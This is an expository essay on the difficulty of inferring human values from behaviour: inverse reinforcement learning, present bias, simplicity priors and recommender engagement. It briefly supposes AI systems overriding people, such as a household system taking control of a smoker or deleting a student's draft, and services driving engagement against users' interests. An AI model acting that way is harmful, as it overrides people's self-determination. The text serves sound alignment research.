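Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces π. With such a planner, the smoker would smoke on the same 27 evenings whether he loved cigarettes, hated them or cared only about stamps.

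Bayes' rule shows where the missing information belongs. The household system needs the probability of the smoker's behaviour given his values, and to get it, it has to average over the planners he might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability the system assigns to planner p before observing any behaviour, so it can't come from that behaviour. The noisily rational rule amounts to giving one planner a probability of 1 and every other planner 0.

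Armstrong and Mindermann describe the result as an instance of Hume's point that statements about what is don't by themselves imply what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning in general, calling its central assumption "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". It adds that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has one. If the smoker is ambivalent, there may be no pair of planner and reward function that describes him well.

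Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the one created by reward shaping. Suppose an observer adds 10 points to the smoker's reward whenever a packet enters the house and subtracts 10 whenever one leaves, with a small deduction for keeping it if he discounts the future. Over time these changes cancel, so his best policy stays the same, although the reward now appears to penalize giving a packet away. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no amount of data from a fixed environment can exclude such additions, even if the observer knows exactly how choices follow from rewards. But if a person acts optimally, watching them in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity remains, because their system is already given what the smoker would do in every situation.

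Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, gives an example in which the observer knows the agent's full program. The agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it keeps pressing another. The program is still compatible with three explanations. The switch might override what the agent wants, or it might free the agent from a constraint that had kept it from pressing the button it preferred. Or the agent might be rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys.

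The smell of smoke on the balcony might work like that switch. It could override the smoker's wish to stop, weaken the social pressure that kept him from doing what he likes, or for ten minutes change what he likes.

### How badly a system could do

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how much harm a system might do if it acts without knowing the person's reward function. They measure this by regret, the difference between the best result the system could have achieved and the result it did achieve, both judged by that function. For any policy the system adopts, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the greatest possible. They take this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues about systems whose reward signal is corrupted.

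Suppose the household system can either buy cigarettes or not, and each result is worth between −1 and 1 to the smoker. Regret is highest, at 2, if the system buys them for a man who values having cigarettes in the house at −1 and not having them at 1. Deciding by coin toss would give him 0 on average, a regret of 1, and would do the same for a man with the opposite values. Changing the odds would help one man and hurt the other, so the system can't guarantee a regret below 1, half the maximum.

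The bound applies to the worst reward function, even if that function is implausible. A system that could rule out implausible reward functions would usually do much better, but it would need some basis for ruling them out.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that, by this measure, three absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

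In one of these pairs, the smoker values nothing, so his reward function is 0 everywhere, and his planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. In another, his reward function gives 1 to whatever he actually does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and his planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. He is then perfectly rational and wants only to do what he does. In the remaining pair, his reward function is the negative of that one, and his planner always takes the action with the lowest reward.

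Adding a line or two to a program for his policy is enough to produce any of these pairs. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. So the absurd pairs are close to as simple as a compatible pair can be.

A further problem affects even a sensible pair. Suppose the smoker wants healthy lungs but gives too much weight to the present. Now reverse the reward function, so that he wants diseased lungs, and reverse the planner, so that he pursues the opposite of what he wants. The two reversals cancel:

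(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation and takes only a few more characters to write. So the system can't use simplicity to work out whether he wants to be healthy or ill.

A reward function and its reverse can both be plausible explanations of the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that her hand is better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could see whether she was weighing the cards or Bob's manner might be able to tell which one she has. But the observer would have to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is difficult with a computer program and harder with a brain.

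The smoker's record is compatible with at least these readings:

| Reading | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | Usually takes the better option, with random slips | Smoking is worth more than not smoking |
| Present-biased quitter | Gives extra weight to tonight | Healthy lungs are worth more than the pleasure of smoking |
| Cue-driven quitter | Smokes when a cue sets him off, and otherwise does what he values | Not smoking is worth more than smoking |
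| Man who values nothing | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function | 0 for everything |
| Man who wants only his routine | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse man | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Man who wants to be ill | Pursues the opposite of what he values, giving extra weight to tonight | Diseased lungs are worth more than healthy ones |

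The claim that a sensible reading is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are informal. A sensible reading has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also differ between cultures and within one person over time. *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post by Armstrong, concludes that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.

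This argument has a gap. If the smoker's brain really does work with something like goals and biases, the shortest program for his behaviour might contain them, and a sensible pair of goals and biases would then be about as simple as the absurd ones. But simplicity still wouldn't rule out the explanation that he wants to be ill. That pair differs by only a few characters from the one describing a present-biased smoker who wants to quit, and which of the two is shorter can depend on the programming language.

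Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the absurd pairs in place. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails to remove them, because each absurd pair has one very simple part. In a note on Armstrong's essay, an editor cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every machine-learning technique for favouring simple models.

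### What people assume about one another

One objection to calling the problem insoluble is that people work out one another's motives every day. A friend who accepts the smoker's packet has little trouble guessing why he is giving it away.

Evans and colleagues tested this kind of guessing with 120 people, who first saw a walker visit a vegetarian café twice. Some then saw the walker set off for the café again but stop instead at a doughnut shop on the way. Others saw the walker take a longer route to the café that avoided the shop. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations that the walker had given in to temptation or avoided it, rather than concluding that the choices were random or that the walker liked long walks.

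Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgments and often agree on them. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions. The friend probably assumes that people have a reason when they give away something they enjoy, and that a step someone takes to avoid a temptation reveals more about him than giving in to it does.

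Everyday success is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly shows that we can predict what people do. The shopkeeper who expects the smoker to buy a packet on Friday will be right whether the smoker is happy smoking or wants to quit. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another post by Armstrong, distinguishes between attributing preferences to people to predict their behaviour and doing so to find out what would satisfy them. The participants in the walking experiment agreed with one another, but the walker was only a figure in a diagram, so the experiment couldn't test whether the participants' judgements were right about anyone's values.

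Armstrong agrees, in the discussion under his essay, that particular reward functions are easy to reject. A reader there describes going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich. The reader could have stabbed himself instead and didn't, which seems enough to reject any theory that he wanted to. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always perverse rules out the man who values nothing, the man who wants only his routine and the perverse man. Assuming that people's apparent preferences are mostly genuine rules out the man who wants to be ill. Critics can call these assumptions modest, but Armstrong replies that they are still extra assumptions, and that very many wrong reward functions remain, many of them simpler than the right one.

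The reader answered that each test eliminates many reward functions, so harmful ones should make up a much smaller share of those that remain. That may be true of most of life, and it is a good reason not to treat the theorem as proof that value learning is hopeless. Armstrong himself says he wants to make inverse reinforcement learning work. But the tests don't help much with the smoker. The contented smoker, the present-biased quitter and the cue-driven quitter all fit these modest assumptions, because all three make sandwiches and avoid stabbing themselves. They may agree about nearly everything except cigarettes.

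Another assumption from the same discussion is that people do much better than chance at getting what they value. All three readings of the smoker can meet this condition over his life as a whole. If the system applies it to his evenings alone, only the contented smoker meets it, because a man who wanted to quit would have done better by tossing a coin every night than by smoking on 27 evenings out of 30. So the assumption can exclude the people whose choices are most conflicted when the system applies it narrowly. Another participant raised a similar worry on a larger scale. If human actions are making the future worse than random actions would, in ways nobody yet understands, a system with this assumption would have to infer that people want the worse future.

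Researchers can sometimes start from values that nobody disputes. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study that assumed professional tennis players want to win the game, and could then infer from their serves what they believed about their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which still treats Armstrong and Mindermann's result as current, discusses learning how people behave in tasks with known rewards and using this to interpret their behaviour elsewhere. The smoker's values, though, are in dispute, and how he plays a game with fixed points may reveal little about what he does when he smells smoke on the balcony.

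To decide among the three remaining readings, the system needs an assumption about how to interpret conflicted choices. It could give more weight to choices that restrict later ones, so that giving away the packet would count for more than his choice on an ordinary evening. It could also give more weight to the preferences he endorses on reflection. Either assumption would favour the reading of him as a quitter, and either would have to be justified by something other than the count of evenings.

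Favouring the quitter is also risky. Armstrong and Mindermann show that when a system can control the behaviour of someone it believes acts irrationally, it can increase its estimate of his reward by taking control. It might lock up the cigarettes or do something far more intrusive, and either would count as help under the formula. They note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination, so it doesn't count the person's loss of control as a harm.

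## Modelling present bias when inferring preferences

A system could add the assumption that the smoker has a present bias. If it had an accurate measure of the bias's strength, it could correct for it, much as someone can still use scales that they know read two kilos too heavy.

### How a cigarette changes in value as it gets closer

Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker a pleasure worth 6 at once and does him harm worth 10 one step later, where a step is whatever unit of time the model uses. Under hyperbolic discounting, he divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures his impatience. With k = 1, his view of the cigarette changes as follows:

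| When he considers it | Pleasure | Later harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps before | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| One step before | 3 | −3.3 | −0.3 |
| At the moment of choice | 6 | −5 | +1 |
| Without any discounting | 6 | −10 | −4 |

A person plans not to smoke and then smokes, although neither the pleasure nor the harm has changed. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every step of delay, can't produce this reversal. When the choice is considered three steps earlier, the pleasure and the harm shrink in the same proportion, so whichever was larger stays larger. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting is consistent in this way, a result that goes back to 1955.

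An observer who sees him smoke and assumes noisily rational choice with no discounting would infer a value of +1. That correctly describes how he weighs the cigarette at that moment, but as an estimate of the undiscounted total it is 5 units too high and has the wrong sign.

Even if the observer knows that k is 1, the smoker's choice to smoke shows only that the pleasure is more than half the harm, which would also be true of a contented smoker for whom the harm was 2. A choice he makes in advance is more useful. If he also prefers, three steps ahead, not to smoke, the harm must be more than 1.25 times the pleasure. Together, the two choices put the harm between 1.25 and 2 times the pleasure, so by his undiscounted values he would be better off without the cigarette. With a different k the limits change, but the lower one stays above 1 as long as k is above zero. The observer can therefore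 tell that the harm outweighs the pleasure without knowing k exactly, provided that neither choice was a random slip.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

Whether the smoker acts on his advance preference depends on what he expects of himself. Economists call a present-biased person naive if they assume they will keep to their plans, and sophisticated if they foresee that they won't. Three steps ahead, a naive smoker would rather not smoke later, so he expects that he won't and sees no danger in keeping the packet. A sophisticated smoker knows that he will smoke if he keeps the packet. To him, keeping it is worth −0.5 and giving it away is worth 0, so he gives it away.

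The man who smoked on 27 evenings and gave away one packet doesn't fit either description well. If he were naive, he would have seen no reason to give the packet away, and if he were sophisticated, he would have done the same every evening, unless doing so had some drawback for him. Perhaps he foresees his lapses only occasionally.

Evans and colleagues built both kinds of agent into the noisily rational rule:

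C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

C is the probability of taking action a in state s, as the person sees that choice from d steps away, where d is 0 when the person actually acts. U is the undiscounted utility of the action, and EU adds to it everything the person expects to follow, with discounting. The number α has the same role as β in the ordinary rule. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there.

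Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent uses C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if it would later choose according to how it evaluates the options now. The sophisticated agent uses C(a′; s′, 0), the rule it will actually follow then.

The two walks that Evans and colleagues showed their participants illustrate the difference. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the vegetarian café but stops at the doughnut shop. A rational person wouldn't take this walk whichever food she preferred, because another branch of the shop is nearer to where Alice starts. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes the longer route to avoid the shop. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop or, if she valued the café enough, walk past the tempting one, correctly expecting to resist.

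### Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

The system that Evans and colleagues built infers five unknowns from the person's walk alone: their utilities; their beliefs about which restaurants are open; whether their discounting is naive, sophisticated or absent; the strength k of any discounting; and the noise parameter α. It starts by treating every value of each unknown, within fixed limits, as equally probable. It then calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each combination of values and applies Bayes' rule. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut, like the cigarette, can be pleasant at first and harmful afterwards.

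Alice's walk alone implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in to temptation on the way. Beth's detour similarly implies that she likes the café enough to choose it over doughnuts, but not enough, given her impatience, to have safely taken the short route.

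If the system doesn't assume that people know everything relevant, it can consider other explanations for their choices. In one version of Beth's walk, a noodle shop on the way is closed. She may have been avoiding doughnuts, or she may have gone to the noodle shop without knowing it was closed and then settled for the café.

For the diner who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, the model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that they prefer the café. The café visit counts for more than either doughnut because the diner took Beth's long route to get there. The probability rises if the system assumes from the start that very noisy choices are unlikely. The model's conclusion is the opposite of the one that counting meals would give, but it is uncertain enough that a system would be wise to look for more evidence before acting on it.

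Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with human judgements in three experiments. In the experiment with 120 people, participants had information about two earlier café visits and rated only four explanations, which the researchers had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. Another experiment gave no history and asked 31 people to explain Alice's walk and 40 to explain Beth's in their own words. These participants suggested false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Alice might not have known about the nearer shop, for instance, or might have liked the other one better. The model's inferences matched their answers on the three leading explanations, and temptation also ranked below these in the model, because it explains the walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

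In the last experiment, 50 people saw all three meals, and 27 of them (54 percent) judged that the diner preferred the café. That majority is within the margin of error, which Evans and colleagues give as 7 percentage points and which is about 14 by the usual formula for a sample of 50. The 54 percent is close to the model's 0.59, but it is a share of people, whereas 0.59 is a degree of confidence. If every participant had been 59 percent confident in the café and had given their best guess, all 50 would have chosen it. The result is still some evidence that people don't simply count meals, since counting would give doughnuts a two-to-one lead and only 23 people chose them.

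### What choices leave open even when the discounting is known

Skalse and Abate studied what a system could learn from unlimited observation of somebody who discounts in a way that isn't exponential.

Their example is a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising costs 16 one step later, and the benefits are worth 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home, which is worth 0, looks better. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a resolute person, who joins and exercises because they keep to their initial preferences.

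Suppose a system knows which of these types it is observing, the exact discounting formula, and how often the person takes each action in every situation. Skalse and Abate prove that, for nearly all tasks that end within a set number of steps, this information is still not enough. Whatever the person's true reward function is, the system can't distinguish it from another that produces the same behaviour but implies different best actions for someone with different discounting. This is a serious limitation because the purpose of modelling the bias was to work out what the person would do without it.

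The smoker can illustrate the problem. Suppose an observer knows that k is 1 and that he is sophisticated. The observer also knows that a cigarette is worth +1 to him at the moment of choice, and that three steps earlier, when he expects to smoke if he keeps the packet, giving it away is worth 0.5 more than keeping it. All three of these men fit:

| Pleasure of smoking | Later harm | Pleasure of making the gift | Undiscounted value of a cigarette |
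|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +1 |

The man in the last row enjoys smoking, suffers no harm from it and likes pleasing his friend. To exclude him, the observer has to assume that the gift had no value apart from getting rid of the cigarettes.

Economists make assumptions of this kind when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people making a series of linked decisions. According to Rawat and Rust, how often people choose each option shows only the differences in value between the options in a given situation. With ten situations and two options in each, there are twenty rewards to estimate but only ten independent choice probabilities. Researchers therefore often treat the reward for one option in each situation, the "anchor", as known. If they also know how people discount future rewards and what people expect to happen,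 they can work out the other ten rewards from the ten probabilities.

Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues that applies the method to readers of serial fiction, setting the immediate value of giving up on a story to zero. This seems reasonable, but a similar assumption is harder to justify for the smoker, because an evening without a cigarette may bring withdrawal in one month and pride in the next. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, a model can fit people's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

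As with reward shaping, changing the circumstances can help. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant. They also cite 2024 work that recovers both rewards and discount factors by comparing experts who plan over different lengths of time. A researcher might similarly compare the smoker's evenings at home with a week in which he has to order cigarettes a day ahead. But the standard framework in this field uses exponential discounting, which describes people who never reverse their plans, so its results don't automatically carry over to the smoker.

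The full reward function isn't always needed. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new circumstances are the same under every reward function that fits the data, and research from 2021 and 2026 has developed this point. The household system could perhaps predict how a higher price would affect his smoking without determining whether smoking is good for him, but it has to determine that for the shopping list.

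### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

A designer who specifies the bias by hand may choose the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

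Shah and colleagues therefore tried to have a neural network learn the bias from behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, so they had to restrict the possibilities. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In addition, they tried assuming either that the system already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

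If some of the rewards are known, the researchers first train the network to predict the person's actions from them. They then hold the network fixed and adjust the unknown rewards until its predictions match what the person did in the remaining tasks. If none of the rewards are known, they first train the network to imitate a simulated agent that plans perfectly, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. Because the network starts as a perfect planner, this method tends to produce an explanation in which the person is roughly rational.

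They tested both methods on simulated people in mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which had a reward or a penalty. Each method used 8,000 examples of behaviour, and when some rewards were known, the network learned from 7,000 of these and had to infer the rewards in the other 1,000. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated discounters as well as overconfident, underconfident and short-sighted planners, each with and without random errors. To score a method, the researchers planned a route using the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the best possible reward the route earned:

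| Method | All simulated people | Naive discounter, no random errors | Naive discounter, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67% | 86% | 53% |
| Network that assumes noisily rational choice | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| Network that learns the bias, with some rewards known | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal choice | 72% | 96% | 48% |

When the system knew none of the rewards, it still earned about 85 or 86 percent on average by learning the bias. Among neural networks, both methods therefore beat the usual assumptions. But networks plan imprecisely. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98 percent, against about 87 percent for a network that learned the bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision loses more reward than learning the bias gains.

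Some of their own results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner did well with naive discounters who made no random errors, even though it had the wrong model of them. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimal choice can work in these mazes because, if a person eventually reaches the best square, an observer who has found that square knows nearly everything needed. When the naive discounters also made random errors, combining bias and error as real people do, the exact planner fell to 48 percent, while the network that had learned the bias from known rewards reached 99 percent.

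Another version of the method skipped the step in which the network first learns to plan perfectly. With the naive discounter, it earned under 3 percent of the possible reward but correctly predicted 71 percent of his moves in new mazes. The network that learned the bias from known rewards earned 91 percent of the reward but predicted only 59 percent of the moves. The better predictor had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, which is the danger Steinhardt and Evans described.

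All of these people were simulated, and Shah and colleagues accept that real people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. The smoker could be impatient about cigarettes but very patient about his pension. A system that learned about him from his savings, where his aims may be easier to establish, could then be misled about his smoking.

### How accurate the model has to be

No model of the smoker's impatience will be exactly right. Suppose an observer knows that the pleasure of a cigarette is 6 and that the cigarette is worth +1 to the smoker at the moment of choice, but has to guess the discount rate k. The observer will estimate the later harm as 5 × (1 + k), which makes the undiscounted value of the cigarette 1 − 5k. With the true k of 1, this is −4. A guess of 0.8 gives −3 and a guess of 1.2 gives −5. The error in the estimated value is proportional to the error in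 k, and the sign is correct for any guess above 0.2, so only an observer who almost ignores discounting would conclude that smoking is good for the smoker.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how far this reassuring pattern holds in general. They measured the error in a model of a person by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real behaviour, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They first proved that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can be arbitrarily close to the real behaviour and still lead to an inferred reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible value. To prove this, though, they had to place the person's deviations at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which is unlikely to occur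 by accident.

Under an extra condition called strong log-concavity, they obtain a useful guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The number c measures how strongly the condition holds. If it holds, a better model of the person lowers the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition means that if raising a reward makes an option less attractive to someone, raising it further can't make the option more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases meet the condition, but they give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

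A sophisticated smoker can violate it too. Let k be 1 and the later harm 10. If smoking gives him a pleasure of 1, he can safely keep the packet because he won't be tempted. If the pleasure is 6, he gives the packet away, as before. If it is 9, he keeps the packet, because smoking looks worthwhile even three steps ahead (2.25 − 2 = +0.25). So as the pleasure grows, keeping the packet becomes less attractive and then more so. The guarantee may therefore fail for people who foresee their own lapses, even though their behaviour is otherwise the best evidence of inner conflict.

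Even where the guarantee applies, it can be too loose to be much use. For a person who is merely more impatient than the model assumes, with exponential discounting on both sides, Hong and colleagues show that:

average divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × |g − h| / ((1 − g)(1 − h))

Here A is the number of options, R is the largest reward, and g and h are the assumed and true discount factors. With two options, rewards of up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true factor of 0.9, the limit is 360. For comparison, if a man smokes on 90 percent of evenings and a model puts the probability at 50 percent, the divergence is only about 0.37.

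Their experiments are more encouraging than this calculation. In simulated mazes and a game in which players land a spacecraft, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers changed their model of the players from near-perfect play towards the imitation, their estimate of where the players were trying to land became more accurate. But the players clearly wanted to land on the pad, so the experiment doesn't test cases where it is unclear what a person wants. The mathematical analysis also assumes that, with the right model, the data would identify a single reward function, so it leaves out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate later described.

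Getting the kind of bias right seems to matter more than getting its strength right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases in small random decision problems, then inferred their rewards using either the correct model or the noisily rational one. The noisily rational model could do worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. Even a model that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness beat one that assumed none. This fits the calculation for the smoker, where any reasonable guess at k gave the correct sign.

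Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. In one of their simulations, a driver merges into a lane of traffic, and the observer must infer which of four reward functions the driver has. They scored the inference by log loss, which is lower when the observer gives more probability to the truth. An observer who treats all four as equally likely scores about 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, he behaved much the same whatever he wanted, and the observer scored 1.383, having learned almost nothing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, he left the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The observer then scored 0.690, about the same as if it had narrowed the four possibilities to two.

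Whether the same would be true of the smoker depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose the pleasure of a cigarette is 6 and the observer is estimating how much harm it does him. Ignoring random errors, a patient man, who doesn't discount, smokes only if the harm is below 6, while an impatient man with k = 1 smokes whenever it is below 12. The observer can therefore tell a harm of 8 from a harm of 20 by the impatient man's choice, but not by the patient man's, because he abstains in both cases. If the observer instead wants to learn whether smoking is good for the man overall, he needs to know whether the harm is above or below 6. A single choice by the patient man settles this, whereas the impatient man might smoke even if the harm is above 6.

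Chan and colleagues relied on simulated people because there is no independent record of a real person's reward function to check the inference against. Researchers could ask people what they value, but they would need to know which biases affected the answers before trusting them. The evidence that modelling a bias recovers people's values therefore comes mostly from cases where the researchers chose the values.

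### Whether impatience is a mistake

Correcting for present bias also requires deciding whose view of the cigarette is right. Evans and colleagues treat a person's undiscounted utilities as their real preferences. In their model, people either don't discount the future or discount it hyperbolically, so it doesn't include a man who consistently cares less about later events. Suppose he halves the weight of everything for each step of delay, and a cigarette gives him 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm one step later. Smoking it is worth 6 − 5 = +1 to him at the moment of choice and 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125 three steps ahead, so he plans to smoke and then does. Becker and Murphy would call him rational. Anyone who calls him biased because the undiscounted total is −4 is objecting to what he cares about.

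The case for correcting a man is stronger when his preferences reverse, because he disagrees with himself. But the reversal doesn't establish which of his views is mistaken. Skalse and Abate say that once preferences change in this way, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another, and they leave open whether the best policy for the new gym member is to exercise or go home. One could favour the smoker's earlier view because he holds it for longer and may be willing to pay to enforce it. But he may also underestimate a pleasure when it is far away and judge it more accurately when it is in front of him. Someone who always sided with his plans could keep postponing his pleasures until he was too old to enjoy them.

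Siding with the smoker's plans wouldn't always justify using the undiscounted total. Suppose the later harm is 7 instead of 10, with the pleasure still at 6 and k still at 1. He wants the cigarette at the moment of choice and when he considers it up to four steps ahead. He would rather not smoke only when the choice is more than five steps away. The undiscounted total is −1, so a system that corrected his bias by setting k to 0 would leave cigarettes off the shopping list, against both his wish in the evening and the plan he had made that afternoon.

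## Separating value from temptation in records of use

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or films to show people, record millions of conflicted choices. The household system observed one man for thirty evenings, whereas a video service can observe millions of people for years and test how they respond to changes in what it shows them. The service mostly records engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, session length and replies. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate from these records how much people value what they watch. Each method depends on an assumption about how value and temptation affect the data differently.

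### One viewer, two decision-makers

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The paper models an online service that is in the host's position and wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing profit.

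The model divides a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 is reflective and, in the economists' sense, sophisticated, because it foresees what system 1 will do. Kleinberg and colleagues count system 2's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Four numbers then determine how a viewer's session goes:

- p is the chance that an item draws her straight on to the next one before she considers leaving. They call this the content's moreishness.
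- q is the chance, after each item, that she would still get something out of another one.
- m is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time an item takes.

While she is interested, she gains m − W per item on average, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items. Once she has had enough, more items are worth nothing to her, but system 1 keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W. Adding the two phases gives:

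expected utility = (m − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 decides whether to open the service in the first place, and doesn't if the expected utility is negative. Suppose that m is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and that the service gradually makes its content more moreish:

| p | Items per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
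| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she no longer visits (a visit would last 11) | 0 (a visit would be worth −5) |

As p rises from 0 to 0.8, her sessions triple in length and their value to her falls to 0. Just above 0.8, she quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey" and remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. They prove that when only p varies, sessions are always longest where utility reaches 0. A service that tested small changes and kept those that lengthened sessions would see session length rise steadily until she quit.

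More data on session length wouldn't help, because p and q are interchangeable in the formula. The viewer watches six items on average whether p is 0.8 and q is 0.5 or p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, and her sessions vary around that average in exactly the same way. But she gains nothing in the first case, while each session is worth 9 to her in the second. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which different values and different ways of choosing combine to produce the same behaviour.

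### When longer sessions are better sessions

Making content more moreish doesn't always hurt the viewer, because gripping content may also be more valuable. Suppose that m = 3 + 2p, while W and q stay the same. Her utility then rises from 4 when p is 0 to 5 when p is 0.5, then falls, reaching 0 when p is about 0.88. Until p reaches 0.5, a service that pursued longer sessions would also benefit her.

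Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for the viewer, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. A drawn-out series of instructional videos is an example of the second case. With no temptation, a short series with m at 3 and q at 0.5 takes two items and is worth 4 to her, while a padded one with m at 1.5 and q at 0.8 takes five items and is worth 2.5. She follows her own judgment in both cases, but the padded series takes longer to teach her what she came to learn.

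Engagement is a good guide to value if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value per item. Suppose that p is never above a, and that m is never further than b from some typical value m₀. If T is the session length for the content that is best for the viewer, then a service that maximises session length costs her at most:

2b × T + a(m₀ + b)/(1 − a)

When a and b are both 0.1, m₀ is 3 and T is 2, the user can lose at most about 0.74, out of a best possible utility of around 4. A service could reasonably rely on its engagement data for content like this.

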